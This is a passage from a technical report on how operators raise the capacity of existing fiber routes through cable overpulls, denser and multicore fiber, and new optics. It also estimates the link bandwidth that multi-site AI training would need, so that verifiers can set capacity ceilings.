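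The investor-day announcement lists Anthropic as a customer. *Lumen CEO* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that Lumen's contracts of this kind totaled over $13.5 billion by November 2026. Overpulls suit the company because they have lower risk and higher margins than new routes. On an August call, Lumen (2026) described the contracts as a way to make money from "underutilized assets".

### Whether a larger cable fits

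Suppose the owner of the 864-strand cable in the worked example installs a 1,728-strand cable in an empty conduit beside it. The new cable has 864 pairs, which could carry 44.2 Pb/s at 51.2 Tb/s each. This raises the route's potential capacity from 22.1 to 66.4 Pb/s. Equipped and lit capacity do not change, because the new strands are dark.

Level 3's original design could allow a much larger increase. Nine spare conduits, each with a 1,728-strand cable, would bring the route to about 420 Pb/s, 19 times the starting figure. Some of those conduits must have been in use long before the AI boom, so this is an upper bound for a ten-conduit route with such cables.

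Level 3's conduits are narrow, however, and a cable needs room to slide. Corning's *RocketRibbon Cable* (2023) recommends a duct of at least 1.5 inches for the company's older 1,728-strand cable. Prysmian's *FlexRibbon™ whitepaper* describes a cable of almost the same thickness as suitable for a 1.25-inch duct. Corning's *RocketRibbon® XD Cable-200 Flow* (2025) lists a much thinner cable. The table shows how much of a 1.25-inch circle each cable would fill.

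| Cable | Strands | Diameter | Share of a 1.25-inch duct | Minimum duct given by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corning, older design | 864 | 0.89 in | 51% | 1.25 in |
| Corning, older design | 1,728 | 1.0 in | 64% | 1.5 in |
| Prysmian | 1,728 | 0.98 in | 61% | 1.25 in |
| Corning, 2025 design | 1,728 | 0.79 in | 40% | – |
| Corning, 2025 design | 3,456 | 1.02 in | 67% | – |

The 2025 cable with 1,728 strands should fit, because it is thinner than the older 864-strand cable, which Corning already accepts in a 1.25-inch duct. The 3,456-strand version is doubtful. It would stay below the 80% limit that the California report gives for blowing, but it is slightly thicker than the older cable for which Corning asks for a wider duct. The report also mentions a more cautious rule that a conduit should be about twice as wide as its cable. None of the cables in the table would meet that rule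 in Level 3's conduits, but manufacturers evidently don't insist on it.

### Pulling and blowing

To pull a cable, a crew ties it to a cord that runs through the conduit and hauls it in from the next handhole. The main obstacle is friction at bends, where the cable presses against the conduit wall. Each bend multiplies the tension by e^(μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. If μ is 0.2, one right-angle bend raises the tension by 37%, and ten multiply it by 23. Corning's 1,728-strand cable can withstand about 600 pounds of tension. Typical runs are 2,000 to 4,000 feet according to the California report, but STL's *Installation of optical fiber cable by blowing jetting* (2025) recommends pulling only for a few hundred meters, mainly on straight routes.

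Blowing, also called jetting, avoids most of that tension. A machine grips the cable and pushes it into the conduit while a compressor forces air in around it. The air drags the cable forward along its whole length, so bends matter much less. In a 1989 paper cited in the California report, the engineer W. Griffioen described sending a cable through 800 meters of conduit with 36 right-angle bends, at speeds up to 60 meters per minute. With the friction assumed above, pulling a cable through that many bends would multiply the tension by about 80,000.

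Sources roughly agree on how far a crew can blow a cable. The California report calls 9,000 feet (2.7 km) a conservative length for one run, and STL prefers blowing for distances over 2 km. In the cable maker Aginode's *White Paper Micro Cable*, experienced installers report reaching 3 km with ordinary cable in conventional ducts. Crews can go further without cutting the cable by placing more blowing machines along the route, each driving the cable through the next stretch.

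Technicians splice the strands where two lengths of cable meet. Modern high-count cables hold the strands in flat or flexible ribbons, typically of 12, and a splicing machine can join a whole ribbon at once. A 1,728-strand cable has 144 ribbons of 12. Several contractors have told the Fiber Optic Association (FOA) that splicing whole ribbons is the best way to join such cables.

### Crew and days for 100 km

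Blowing 100 km of 1,728-strand cable into conduit would take about 37 runs of 9,000 feet. At 60 meters per minute, each run would take about 46 minutes, but a heavy cable may move more slowly, and the crew also has to check the conduit, set up the machines and move to the next handhole. The table's rough estimate assumes one run per crew per day and ten minutes to prepare and splice each ribbon.

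| Task | Quantity | Crew-days |
|---|---|---|
| Blowing the cable | 37 runs, one per day | 37 |
| Splicing every strand | 36 joints × 144 ribbons × 10 minutes | 108 |
| Splicing only 48 strands | 36 joints × 4 ribbons × 10 minutes | 3, plus travel and setup |

Two five-person blowing crews and six two-person splicing teams could finish the whole cable in about 19 working days. Conduit repairs, bad weather and testing could easily stretch this to two months. Pulling the cable would take 82 to 164 runs, compared with 37 for blowing, with people and equipment at both ends of each run.

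The bottom row of the table matters most for breakout time. The 20 full pairs needed for a petabit per second fit in four ribbons, so an operator in a hurry could splice those and leave the other 140 ribbons for later. The schedule would then depend mainly on blowing the cable, and ten crews could cover 100 km in about a week if the conduit was clear and the cable was already on reels. A 700-mile route would take about 410 runs, or four working weeks for 20 crews. That is similar to Lumen's monthly mileage in the summer of 2025, so the assumption of one run per crew per day looks reasonable. The amplifiers could well take longer than the cable.

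### What the work looks like from the road

A cable-blowing crew brings a reel on a trailer, a large compressor and the blowing machine. For a 9,000-foot run, the 1,728-strand cable alone weighs about 1,450 pounds. The crew opens a handhole, feeds the cable in and may be gone by evening. Splicers come later with a van or a tent, and splicing every strand at a joint would take them about three days at the pace assumed above.

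Trenching is much easier to see than blowing cable through spare conduit, because a trench leaves a strip of disturbed soil that a satellite can photograph long after the crew has left. Crews have to plow or excavate the whole route, or bore under it. In rocky soil they remove the rock, line the trench with softer material and fill it in. Blown cable leaves no mark between handholes, so a satellite would have to pass over one of the 37 handholes during the few hours when a truck was there.

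Even a good photograph of the truck would not show whether its reel holds cable for an AI company, because repair crews and ordinary telephone companies use the same equipment. An inspector at the roadside could learn more by reading the strand count on the cable and seeing which conduit it enters.

Some overpulls require digging. Corning recommends a 24-by-36-inch underground box for a splice on one of its older 288-strand cables, and a 36-by-60-inch box for a 1,728-strand cable. On a route built for thin cable, crews may have to replace the boxes at the splice points. New amplifier buildings are even easier to see. When Lumen had finished 2,500 route miles in 2025, it was building at 176 amplifier sites. At one site per 50 miles, these could serve 8,800 route miles, so Lumen probably did much of the building work before installing the cable.

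### Replacing the cable in a full conduit

If every conduit is full, the owner can replace an old cable with a denser one. In an announcement by Lumen (2024), Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, said a new cable design would fit "two-to-four times the amount of fiber" into Lumen's existing conduit. A year later, Lumen said the new cable doubled the amount of fiber. In Fierce Network's *AI could breathe new life into Lumen*, a Corning representative also said the company had doubled the strand count within the same outside diameter, with cables for Lumen going from 864 to 1,728 strands.

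By Corning's own dimensions, the number of strands has doubled with almost no increase in thickness. Its older 1,728-strand cable is 1.0 inch thick, and its 2025 cable with 3,456 strands is 1.02 inches thick. The count can quadruple where the old cable was small for its conduit. For example, a 1,728-strand cable could replace a 432-strand cable in a 1.25-inch duct, but part of the gain would come from using space that the old cable had left empty.

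In the worked example, a 1,728-strand replacement cable would raise the single conduit's potential capacity from 22.1 to 44.2 Pb/s. But the old cable has 16 lit strands, and the owner would have to move their traffic elsewhere before cutting them. With one spare conduit, the owner can install a new cable there, transfer the traffic to it and then replace the old cable, all without a long interruption. The two 1,728-strand cables would have a potential capacity of 88.5 Pb/s, four times the original figure.

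An owner can also use the conduit for new kinds of fiber. Most of the recent gain in density came from thinner strands and better packing, which together doubled the number of strands that fit in a given space. According to Lightwave's *Fiber's AI densification* (2026), manufacturers reduced the width of a strand from 250 to 190 microns, which alone cuts its cross-section by 42%. Gary Bolton, who wrote the article and heads the Fiber Broadband Association, expects a larger gain from multicore fiber, in which one strand contains several separate paths for light. Companies have agreed on initial standards for a four-core strand, and Bolton writes that the technology is moving toward large-scale deployment. Combined with the earlier doubling, four cores give eight times as many light paths in the same space as first-generation fiber.

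If each core could carry as much as an ordinary strand, a 1,728-strand cable with four cores per strand would have a potential capacity of 177 Pb/s. A verifier who read "1,728" on the jacket and assumed one core per strand would underestimate that capacity by a factor of four. The equipment at the ends and in the huts would have to serve every core separately, so the extra capacity would add to equipment costs.

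Hollow-core fiber guides light through an air-filled core instead of solid glass. Its main benefit for distant AI sites is speed, because light travels about 47% faster in air than in ordinary fiber. Over 700 miles, the one-way delay falls from about 5.5 to 3.8 milliseconds. Unlike denser packing, hollow-core fiber does not fit more strands into a cable. An owner cannot convert buried fiber to multicore or hollow-core fiber, so installing either one requires an empty conduit or a cable the owner is willing to remove.

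### Blocked conduits, missing routes and scarce cable

A conduit on a map may not be usable. Heavy loads can crush it, and water or soil can get in where a joint has failed. ACOME's *Qualifying cable blowing performances* notes that even in a sound conduit the cable sometimes stops before the far end, because real routes are never completely straight and every bend adds friction. A crew can often repair a blockage by digging one hole, which costs far less than a new trench. But a few such holes could add weeks to a job, and they would be visible.

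The spare conduit also doesn't go everywhere. According to Telecom Ramblings, this is why Lumen invested in conduit on 55 additional routes. Its long-term rights to use that conduit let it install and control its own fiber. A verifier therefore can't assume that the company with cable in a conduit owns the conduit or the land around it. Where no suitable conduit is available, a company has to dig. Lumen is building a new route from Seattle to Minneapolis and expects it to be available by the end of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen builds new long-haul broadband route from Seattle to Minneapolis*.

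Poor records can slow the work too. Owners who have lost track of old fiber have probably lost track of empty conduit as well, since no customers complain when it fails. Lumen's network combines conduit from at least three earlier companies. An undeclared conduit may therefore reflect poor records rather than concealment, and a declared spare may be blocked or already full. Testing each conduit from end to end would show whether it is usable, but this takes a crew and the owner's cooperation.

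Finally, there may not be enough cable. *Lumen, Corning Strike Fiber Supply Deal*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports that in 2024 Corning agreed to reserve 10% of its global fiber capacity for Lumen in each of the next two years. A buyer without such a deal may have to wait. A shortage would hold back a national building program much more than a single link between two AI sites. A 700-mile link with 1,728-strand cable needs about 1.2 million fiber miles, while Lumen plans to add about 10 million each year. A company that already had the cable on reels would not have to wait for the factory.

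## How new optics raise the capacity of old fiber

An operator can add capacity to a route by using dark strands or spare conduit, or by replacing the equipment on strands that are already lit. Around 2001, a good commercial system could send about 0.8 Tb/s through one strand. Systems on sale today can send 51.2 Tb/s through the same fiber, 64 times as much. This growth has a physical limit that engineers can calculate, so a verifier can estimate the most data any strand could carry.

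### Three ways to send more through one strand

One way to raise an old fiber's capacity is to add channels. In wavelength multiplexing, a filter merges the light from all the transponders into one strand, and a matching filter at the far end separates it. Each channel has its own slot of frequencies, around 193 terahertz (THz) for the infrared light that long links use. A training slide by Cisco (2025) lists 40, 80 and 96 as typical numbers of channels in the C band. Forty channels have slots 100 gigahertz (GHz) wide. Halving the width makes room for 80, and 96 slots of 50 GHz fill a band of 4.8 THz, leaving no space for another channel.

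Another way is to put more data on each channel. A transmitter sends data as a rapid series of symbols, each a brief, fixed state of the light wave. In systems from around 2001, the light was either on or off, so a symbol carried one bit and the receiver only had to measure brightness. Modern receivers use coherent detection, in which they mix the incoming light with light from their own laser to measure the wave's phase (its position in its cycle) as well as its strength. They do this separately for two polarizations, which are perpendicular directions in which light can vibrate. The transmitter can then use many combinations of strength and phase. With 16 combinations, a symbol carries 4 bits on each polarization, and with 256 it carries 8.

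Engineers have also made symbols shorter, so more fit into each second. The standard 800 Gb/s plug-in module for links of about 100 km sends 118.2 billion symbols per second, according to Gazettabyte's *Ciena sends a 1.6T optical lambda over a 470km link*. Each symbol carries 4 bits on each of two polarizations, for a total of 946 Gb/s. About 15% of this goes to error correction and other overhead, which leaves 800 Gb/s.

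A channel takes up roughly as many gigahertz as it sends billions of symbols per second, so faster symbols do not by themselves raise the strand's total capacity. Ciena's newest long-distance transponder sends 200 billion symbols per second and needs a 200 GHz slot. Only 24 of its channels fit in the C band, compared with 96 older 50 GHz channels. The main benefit of faster symbols is that the operator needs fewer transponders. To raise the total within a band, engineers have to fit more bits into each hertz of spectrum.

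The remaining way is to use more of the spectrum. The C band covers wavelengths from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers, where glass absorbs very little light. The L band extends from there up to 1,625 nanometers, and the S band extends down to 1,460. The E and O bands cover still shorter wavelengths, and the U band covers wavelengths longer than those in the L band. The six bands span about 59 THz, more than 13 times the width of the C band as formally defined.

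Long links use so little of this range mainly because of their amplifiers. The usual kind contains fiber with traces of erbium, which boosts light only in the C and L bands. The S band needs thulium instead, and researchers have developed amplifiers with bismuth for the E and O bands.

### What noise and distance cost

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum data rate, however clever the equipment at its ends. For light with two polarizations, the limit is:

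**C = 2B log₂(1 + SNR)**

C is the data rate in bits per second, and B is the width of the spectrum in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is signal power divided by noise power. The factor of 2 accounts for the two polarizations of light, each of which carries its own data.

At an SNR of 15 decibels, the signal is 31.6 times as strong as the noise. The base-2 logarithm of 1 + 31.6 is 5.03, so each polarization can carry about 5 bits per symbol. Two polarizations across a 4.8 THz C band can therefore carry 2 × 4.8 trillion × 5.03, or about 48 Tb/s.

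Doubling that to 10 bits per symbol in the same band would mean doubling the logarithm, so the number inside it would have to be squared, from 32.6 to about 1,064. The signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 34 times as high. If each combination of strength and phase is a dot on a chart, going from 5 bits to 10 means fitting 1,024 dots instead of 32 into the same area, so much less noise is enough to blur each dot into its neighbors.

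A signal that needs a better SNR can't travel as far. An amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal and adds some of its own, so noise builds up roughly in proportion to the number of amplifiers. With the same equipment, a link that needs 34 times the SNR can have only a thirty-fourth as many amplifiers. A 1,700-mile route with an amplifier every 50 miles would shrink to 50 miles.

By the same arithmetic, an operator can extend a link much farther while giving up relatively little capacity. Doubling the distance halves the SNR, which removes about one bit per symbol on each polarization. In the example, the limit falls from 48 to 39 Tb/s. Products follow a similar pattern. A plug-in module from the network equipment maker Juniper sends 800 Gb/s over 450 km, 600 Gb/s over 900 km or 400 Gb/s over 1,800 km, so each doubling of the distance lowers the rate by 200 Gb/s.

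Increasing the laser power soon stops improving the SNR because of fiber nonlinearity. Intense light slightly changes how the glass bends light, so each channel distorts itself and its neighbors. In the model engineers normally use, this distortion grows with the cube of the power. At the power that gives the highest SNR, the distortion is half as large as the amplifier noise. Doubling the power from there makes the distortion eight times as large and lowers the SNR by 40%.

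Operators often keep optical power well below the best level. *Ultrawideband optical fibre throughput in the presence of total optical power constraints* (2024), a modeling study from University College London (UCL), gives reasons including the ratings of switches, poor splices and eye safety. When the study capped total power, adding more bands did not let the fiber carry more data under some conditions, because the operator has to spread the same power over more channels.

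### The upgrade ladder

The table shows how far commercial systems have come on one strand.

| Approximate date | Channels × rate | Total | Spectrum | Bits per second per hertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 80 × 10 Gb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 4.0 THz (C) | 0.2 |
| 2013 | 96 × 100 Gb/s | 9.6 Tb/s | 4.8 THz (C) | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 64 × 400 Gb/s | 25.6 Tb/s | 4.8 THz (C) | 5.3 |
| 2025–2026 | 64 × 800 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | 9.6 THz (C and L) | 5.3 |

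The dates mark when each step was in commercial use or close to it, though some operators moved earlier or later. The 2021 row is based on Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *NeoPhotonics demos 400ZR+ QSFP-DD module over 800 km in 75GHz-spaced DWDM system*, which reports that the maker expected general availability in the second quarter of that year. The last row draws on Lightwave's *Coherent* (2025), which describes an 800 Gb/s L-band module announced in February 2025. Gareau (2026) said in *Optics In and Around the Data Center*, a June 2026 talk for Ciena, that 800 Gb/s modules were starting to ramp up, while 400 Gb/s modules were shipping by the hundreds of thousands per year.

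From top to bottom, the number of channels falls from 80 to 64, but capacity rises 64-fold because the channels use 2.4 times as much spectrum and carry about 27 times as many bits per hertz. A verifier who counted only the channels, or the transponders that produce them, would wrongly conclude that the strand's capacity had fallen.

The last doubling comes entirely from the L band, since the 800 Gb/s channels in the table carry no more data per hertz than the 400 Gb/s ones. On a long route, an operator may be able to move from 100 to 400 Gb/s channels in the C band by working only at the ends, but adding the L band to a C-band system requires new amplifiers in every hut.

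Some C-band upgrades also require work along the route, because older filters at network junctions have fixed 50 GHz slots that are too narrow for wider channels. Cisco estimates in its slides on plug-in optics, also from 2025, that replacing these filters with flexible ones adds 20% to a fiber's capacity, the difference between 80 and 96 slots. It puts the gain from 400 Gb/s modules at 60% and from 1.2 Tb/s modules at 140%. These figures are consistent with a starting point of 80 channels at 200 Gb/s, or 16 Tb/s. The 400 Gb/s modules also take up 95% less rack space than the equipment they replace.

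Announcements of faster channels can exaggerate the gain in a fiber's total capacity. In April 2026 the network operator GNM (2026) reported that it had moved busy routes from 800 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s per channel without adding fiber. Each channel's capacity doubled, but the fiber's total may have risen much less. Ciena, which supplied the equipment, told Gazettabyte that its new modem fits about 15% more data into the same spectrum than existing links do. Internet2, a US research network, had already fitted an 800 Gb/s channel into 102 GHz in 2021 (Wilkinson, 2021, *First Internet2 Next Generation Infrastructure 800G Single-carrier Link Online*). Two such channels carry 1.6 Tb/s in 204 GHz, nearly the same amount of spectrum as one new channel uses.

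### Upgrades of working networks

The Southern Cross network is one of the best-documented cases of old fiber getting new optics. Its two submarine cables total 30,000 km and connect Australia and New Zealand with the US West Coast. They opened in November 2000 and January 2001. Ciena's *ACG Research* puts their maximum capacity then at 240 Gb/s, in 2.5 Gb/s channels. In 2001 the owner had installed 80 Gb/s of that.

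By January 2003 Southern Cross had an installed capacity of 480 Gb/s, twice the original maximum. Upgrades in 2009 and 2010 brought it to 1.2 Tb/s. In 2011 Southern Cross introduced new equipment from Ciena, which let it move from 10 Gb/s channels to 40 Gb/s in 2012 and 100 Gb/s in July 2013. Ciena reported at the time that lit capacity rose to 1.6 and then 2.6 Tb/s. Southern Cross (2016) announced a total of 5.8 Tb/s in January 2016, with a potential of 14 Tb/s.

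Lit capacity therefore grew about 72-fold in 15 years, but some of that growth came from using capacity that the original system had left unused. The maximum capacity grew 58-fold, from 0.24 to 14 Tb/s, which is a better measure of what the optics contributed. That is close to the ladder's factor of 64, even though these cables are far longer than any US land route. The upgrades put new equipment in the shore stations and kept the existing cables and amplifiers on the seabed.

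Converge Digest's *Southern Cross Adds Terabit Trans-Pacific Capacity with Ciena* (2014) reported on January 14 that Southern Cross would add 500 Gb/s to each cable by July, and the company later confirmed that it reached the resulting 3.6 Tb/s during 2014. The six-month schedule was probably much longer than the installation itself, because a commercial owner has no reason to hurry and has to keep customers' traffic running.

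Other cables have had similar upgrades. IEEE ComSoc's *C&W Networks Upgrades Pan Caribbean Submarine Cable Networks with Ciena* (2022) reports a tenfold increase in capacity, to over 32 Tb/s, on a cable between the United States, Jamaica and Colombia. In 2026 the Malaysian company TIME dotCom put 1 Tb/s channels on the FASTER cable between Japan and the United States. The new equipment needed no extra space or power, according to Converge Digest's *Ciena Powers 1 Tbps Single Carrier Upgrade on FASTER Transpacific Cable*.

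ESnet, the network that connects the US Department of Energy's laboratories, gives a better idea of how long the work takes on land. ESnet moved most of its traffic from fiber it shared with Internet2 to fiber of its own, so this was not a case of new optics on the same strands. It had secured long-term rights to a national fiber pair in 2011. According to ESnet, its contractors began installing optical equipment in November 2019 and, despite the COVID-19 pandemic, finished by the following autumn at all of the more than 300 sites, along about 15,000 miles of dark fiber.

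That is at least 27 sites per month. A 700-mile route has about 13 amplifier huts and two ends, so equipping it at ESnet's pace would take a little over two weeks. ESnet's contractors worked along many routes at once, and they had to test the system and fix faults afterward. Even so, the project supports the guess that an operator with a continuous dark pair needs weeks or a few months to light it.

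The network's total bandwidth kept rising after the big project ended, from more than 46 Tb/s in 2022 (ESnet, 2024) to 84.5 Tb/s in May 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *ESnet SA3CC May 2026*). The network's core links each carry 1.2 to 1.6 Tb/s, in three or four 400 Gb/s channels. A full fiber pair could carry more than 30 times as much.

Operators don't always keep their old fiber. Between 2019 and February 2021, Internet2 replaced the filters on all its east-west long-haul routes with flexible ones. It also switched most of its fiber from a type called LEAF to SMF-28, which Wilkinson describes as a better match for coherent equipment. LEAF spreads pulses less, which suited the systems of its day but worsens distortion between channels. Internet2 chose better fiber where it could get it, so LEAF strands may still be useful, but the switch suggests they have a lower maximum capacity.

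### Laboratory records and products on sale

Researchers have transmitted far more than the 51.2 Tb/s in the ladder. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and its international partners hold the recent records for a single strand of standardized fiber. The table combines NICT's *World Record 402 Tb/s Transmission in a Standard Commercially Available Optical Fiber*, *Novel Transmission Technique Enables World Record 430 Tb/s* (2025) and *World Record* (2026).

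| Record | Presented | Fiber and distance | Bands and spectrum | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 402 Tb/s | March 2024 | 50 km of standard fiber in a laboratory | O, E, S, C, L, U; 37.6 THz | 1,505 |
| 430 Tb/s | October 2025 | 10 km of G.654 fiber in a laboratory | O, E, S, C, L; 30.1 THz | 706, plus 209 with three light paths each |
| 450 Tb/s | March 2026 | 39 km of installed fiber in London | O, E, S, C, L; 42.4 THz | 1,273 |

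The 2025 result relies on G.654, a type of fiber with a wider core than standard fiber. G.654 was designed for undersea cables, although companies now also use it between data centers. Light in the O band has a short enough wavelength to travel through the wider core in three patterns at once. The researchers put separate data on each pattern and roughly tripled what the O band could carry.

The London experiment matters most for old fiber because it used installed fiber. The researchers sent light from UCL to a data center in the Docklands and back, mostly underground. Installed fiber loses more light than fiber on a laboratory reel because it has splices, connectors and repaired cuts. The experiment showed that ordinary strands already under a city can carry nearly nine times the highest capacity in the ladder.

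However, none of the three experiments was a working 450-terabit link. The researchers filled part of the spectrum with shaped noise instead of data channels, and processed the received signals afterward rather than as they arrived. The headline rates also assume an ideal error-correcting code. The 2024 team also applied standard codes and got 378 Tb/s, 6% less than its headline rate. The same loss would reduce the London figure to about 423 Tb/s.

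Distance is a bigger obstacle. All three links were 50 km or shorter, and a long route would need amplifiers for every band in every hut. *Ultra-Wideband Transmission Systems From an Energy Perspective* (2026) combines measurements of such amplifiers with a model of a 1,000 km link. In the model, using five bands instead of just the C and L bands carries 2.98 times the data but takes 48% more energy per bit. Total power use would therefore rise about 4.4-fold, which many existing huts could not supply. If commercial systems achieved the same increase in capacity, a pair that carries 51.2 Tb/s today could carry about 150 Tb/s.

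Products on sale are more modest. Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s modem went on general sale at the end of September 2024. In a trial on the carrier Arelion's live network, it sent a 1.6 Tb/s channel over 470 km in Virginia. The C and L bands each hold 24 such channels, for a total of 76.8 Tb/s. This is probably the source of the figure of 76 Tb/s per pair in the report about Nvidia's fiber purchases. Before a conference in March 2026, Ciena announced more compact amplifiers and 1.6 Tb/s modules small enough to plug into a router. Gareau lists two standards for such modules, one for links of about 100 km and one for about 1,000 km.

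Over longer distances the same modem runs at a lower rate. In March 2025 Lumen and Ciena sent a 1.2 Tb/s channel over 3,050 km between Denver and Dallas without regenerating it (converting it back into data and resending it) along the way. They called it the longest such signal in the world. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network* compares it with a 1.6 Tb/s channel that AT&T had sent over 296 km two weeks earlier. Lumen's trial used a single channel on fiber with unusually low loss. It shows that a product on sale can reach that rate and distance on such fiber, but a full strand of such channels, or an older cable, might do worse.

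### A ceiling for each strand

A verifier can use Shannon's formula to set a ceiling on a strand's capacity that does not depend on the equipment the operator has installed. The C and L bands together have a bandwidth, B, of 9.6 THz, so at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels the limit is 96.5 Tb/s. NICT estimates about 100 Tb/s for a standard strand in these two bands, and the maximum that Nokia advertises is similar.

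The limit is not very sensitive to errors in the SNR. If a verifier assumed 15 decibels and the true figure was 20, the actual ratio of signal to noise would be about three times the assumed one, but the limit would rise by only a third, to 128 Tb/s. A mistake about the bands would matter more, because the limit is proportional to the spectrum. At 15 decibels, the 42.4 THz of the London experiment would allow 426 Tb/s, more than four times the figure for the C and L bands.

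On a long route, the amplifiers determine which bands the operator can use, so the verifier needs to look inside the huts. If they contain only C-band amplifiers, the operator cannot use the L band over that route without visiting every hut. A short link between two sites in the same city may have no amplifiers, in which case the operator can open new bands by changing only the equipment at the ends. For such a link, 450 Tb/s per strand is a more prudent ceiling than 100 Tb/s. Jarmolovičius, Semrau and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising O-to-U Band Transmission Using Fast ISRS Gaussian Noise Numerical Integral Model*, calculated that a standard strand filled from the O band to the U band could carry up to 747 Tb/s over 80 km.

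A fiber's maximum capacity falls as its length increases. In a 2026 trial by Ciena and Meta, a fiber pair carried 18 Tb/s over 16,608 km between Singapore and California, Computer Weekly reports. Older undersea cables carry less. Hardy reports in *Unity Submarine Cable System doubles capacity via Infinera's ICE6 800G* that new optics doubled the capacity of the 9,620 km Unity cable between Japan and the United States, but only to 7.4 Tb/s per pair.

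The quality of the fiber also affects capacity. If poor splices or old glass add 3 decibels of signal loss between each pair of amplifiers, the SNR falls by about half and the C and L bands together lose roughly 18 Tb/s. A verifier can measure the signal loss with the same reflectometer that technicians use before lighting a strand. Hollow-core fiber can instead raise capacity. *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (2026) describes an experiment that sent more than 400 Tb/s each way simultaneously through a single strand, over a distance that works out to 60 km. An operator who has installed such fiber would not need separate strands for the two directions.

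How much of a fiber pair's maximum capacity an operator can use today depends on its optics. Over the distance of about 1,130 km between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, Juniper's module would have to drop to its 400 Gb/s setting. If each channel took a 150 GHz slot and similar modules also filled the L band, a pair would carry 25.6 Tb/s. Ciena's modem at 1.2 Tb/s, with 200 GHz per channel, would give 57.6 Tb/s. That modem has already run at 1 Tb/s on a working cable of similar length, the 1,055 km link between Batam and Jakarta, according to Converge Digest's *Ciena WL6e Powers 1 Tbps Wave on Indonesia’s Matrix Cable* (2026). Distance also affects California's research network CENIC, which now plugs 800 Gb/s modules directly into its routers on most of its backbone but still uses separate transponder boxes on three long segments.

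A capacity limit based on physics also stays valid longer than one based on current products. The 240 Gb/s maximum for Southern Cross was out of date within about two years. If a verifier in 2001 had calculated a limit of 48 Tb/s for the C band of one strand, assuming a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, that figure would have been 60 times the capacity of the best systems of the day. It would still hold today, since Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s channels, the fastest in the products described here, carry a total of 38.4 Tb/s when they fill the C band.

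In the worked example, the eight pairs with line systems have an equipped capacity of 410 Tb/s, but their ceiling at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels is 772 Tb/s. To be confident that a long link stayed below one petabit per second, a verifier could therefore allow at most 10 equipped pairs, although 19 would stay below it with today's 800 Gb/s channels. On a short link without amplifiers, the London result of 450 Tb/s is a better guide, and the limit would be two pairs.

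## How much of a cable multi-site AI training needs

The 864-strand cable in the worked example could carry 22.1 Pb/s. A training run spread over several sites might use a quarter of that capacity or a small fraction of one channel, depending on the model's size and how long the sites can take to exchange results.

Developers train a large model in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which lists a proposed change to each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In data-parallel training, each site has a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and all make the same changes, so their copies stay identical. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Engineers also split the model itself among chips, but most ways of doing that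 require the chips to exchange data much more often, so engineers normally use them only within a site.

A site doesn't have to send its gradient separately to every other site. The sites can form a ring in which each one adds its own numbers to what it receives from one neighbor and passes the sum to the next. If data travel both ways around the ring, each link carries about one number per parameter in each direction, however many sites there are. The data rate that a link needs is therefore:

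**link rate = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed for the exchange**

Epoch AI gives the example of a business internet connection that might carry 10 Gb/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds. In one second it can deliver about 9 gigabits, which is enough for the gradient of a model with 560 million parameters at 16 bits per parameter. By comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters.

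### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run

Epoch AI applies this formula to a scenario in which 23 linked sites carry out a training run about 100 times larger than any at the time. The sites' 3.7 million GPUs (the chips that do the training) would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 100 days.

The time allowed for an exchange depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve the gradient. Epoch AI puts this limit at 1.1 billion tokens per batch, extrapolating from published experiments. At that size, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows the exchanges to lengthen the run by at most 5%, so each must finish within about 250 milliseconds.

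At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model is 1.15 Pb. A 6 Pb/s link sends that in 0.19 seconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of the network, for a total of about 0.22 seconds. At 51.2 Tb/s per fiber pair, 6 Pb/s requires 118 pairs, which Epoch AI rounds to 120. Those 120 pairs contain 240 strands, which is 28% of an 864-strand cable and 15 times as many as the owner has lit in the worked example.

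The batch size is the least certain input. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, used at most 63 million tokens per batch, and Epoch AI assumes 17 times that. If the best batch size were half what Epoch AI assumes, each step would take 2.4 seconds and the 5% allowance would shrink to 120 milliseconds. Light would still spend 24 of those milliseconds in transit, so the required link rate would double to about 12 Pb/s.

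Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. About $290 million of that is for the cable, at $53,000 per kilometer to bury it and $6,700 per kilometer for the fiber and its casing. The other $120 million is for switches, about 240 for each data center. By comparison, the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks $150 billion.

The network would probably cost much more than Epoch AI estimates, because Epoch AI's list contains no transponders. Each of the 23 links would need 7,500 channels of 800 Gb/s with a transponder at each end, or 345,000 transponders for the whole ring. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would add $3.45 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI also excludes amplifiers, which it expects to add $500 to $1,000 per kilometer. With huts every 50 miles, that is $40,000 to $80,000 per hut, which seems low for amplifying 120 fiber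 pairs. But even at ten times Epoch AI's estimate, the network would add less than 2% to the cost of the buildings and racks, so its cost would not deter anyone who could afford the training run.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power there, since a distributed training run is harder to engineer and has more points of failure. A cap on facility size would remove that option.

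### Smaller models and slower exchanges

The scenario assumes an enormous model and a very short exchange. The table changes both assumptions but keeps 16 bits per parameter and rounds the step to 5 seconds.

| Parameters | Time for one exchange | Link rate | What can carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 trillion | 0.2 seconds | 5.8 Pb/s | About 120 pairs |
| 72 trillion | 5 seconds (one step) | 230 Tb/s | 5 pairs |
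| 72 trillion | 2,500 seconds (500 steps) | 461 Gb/s | 1 channel |
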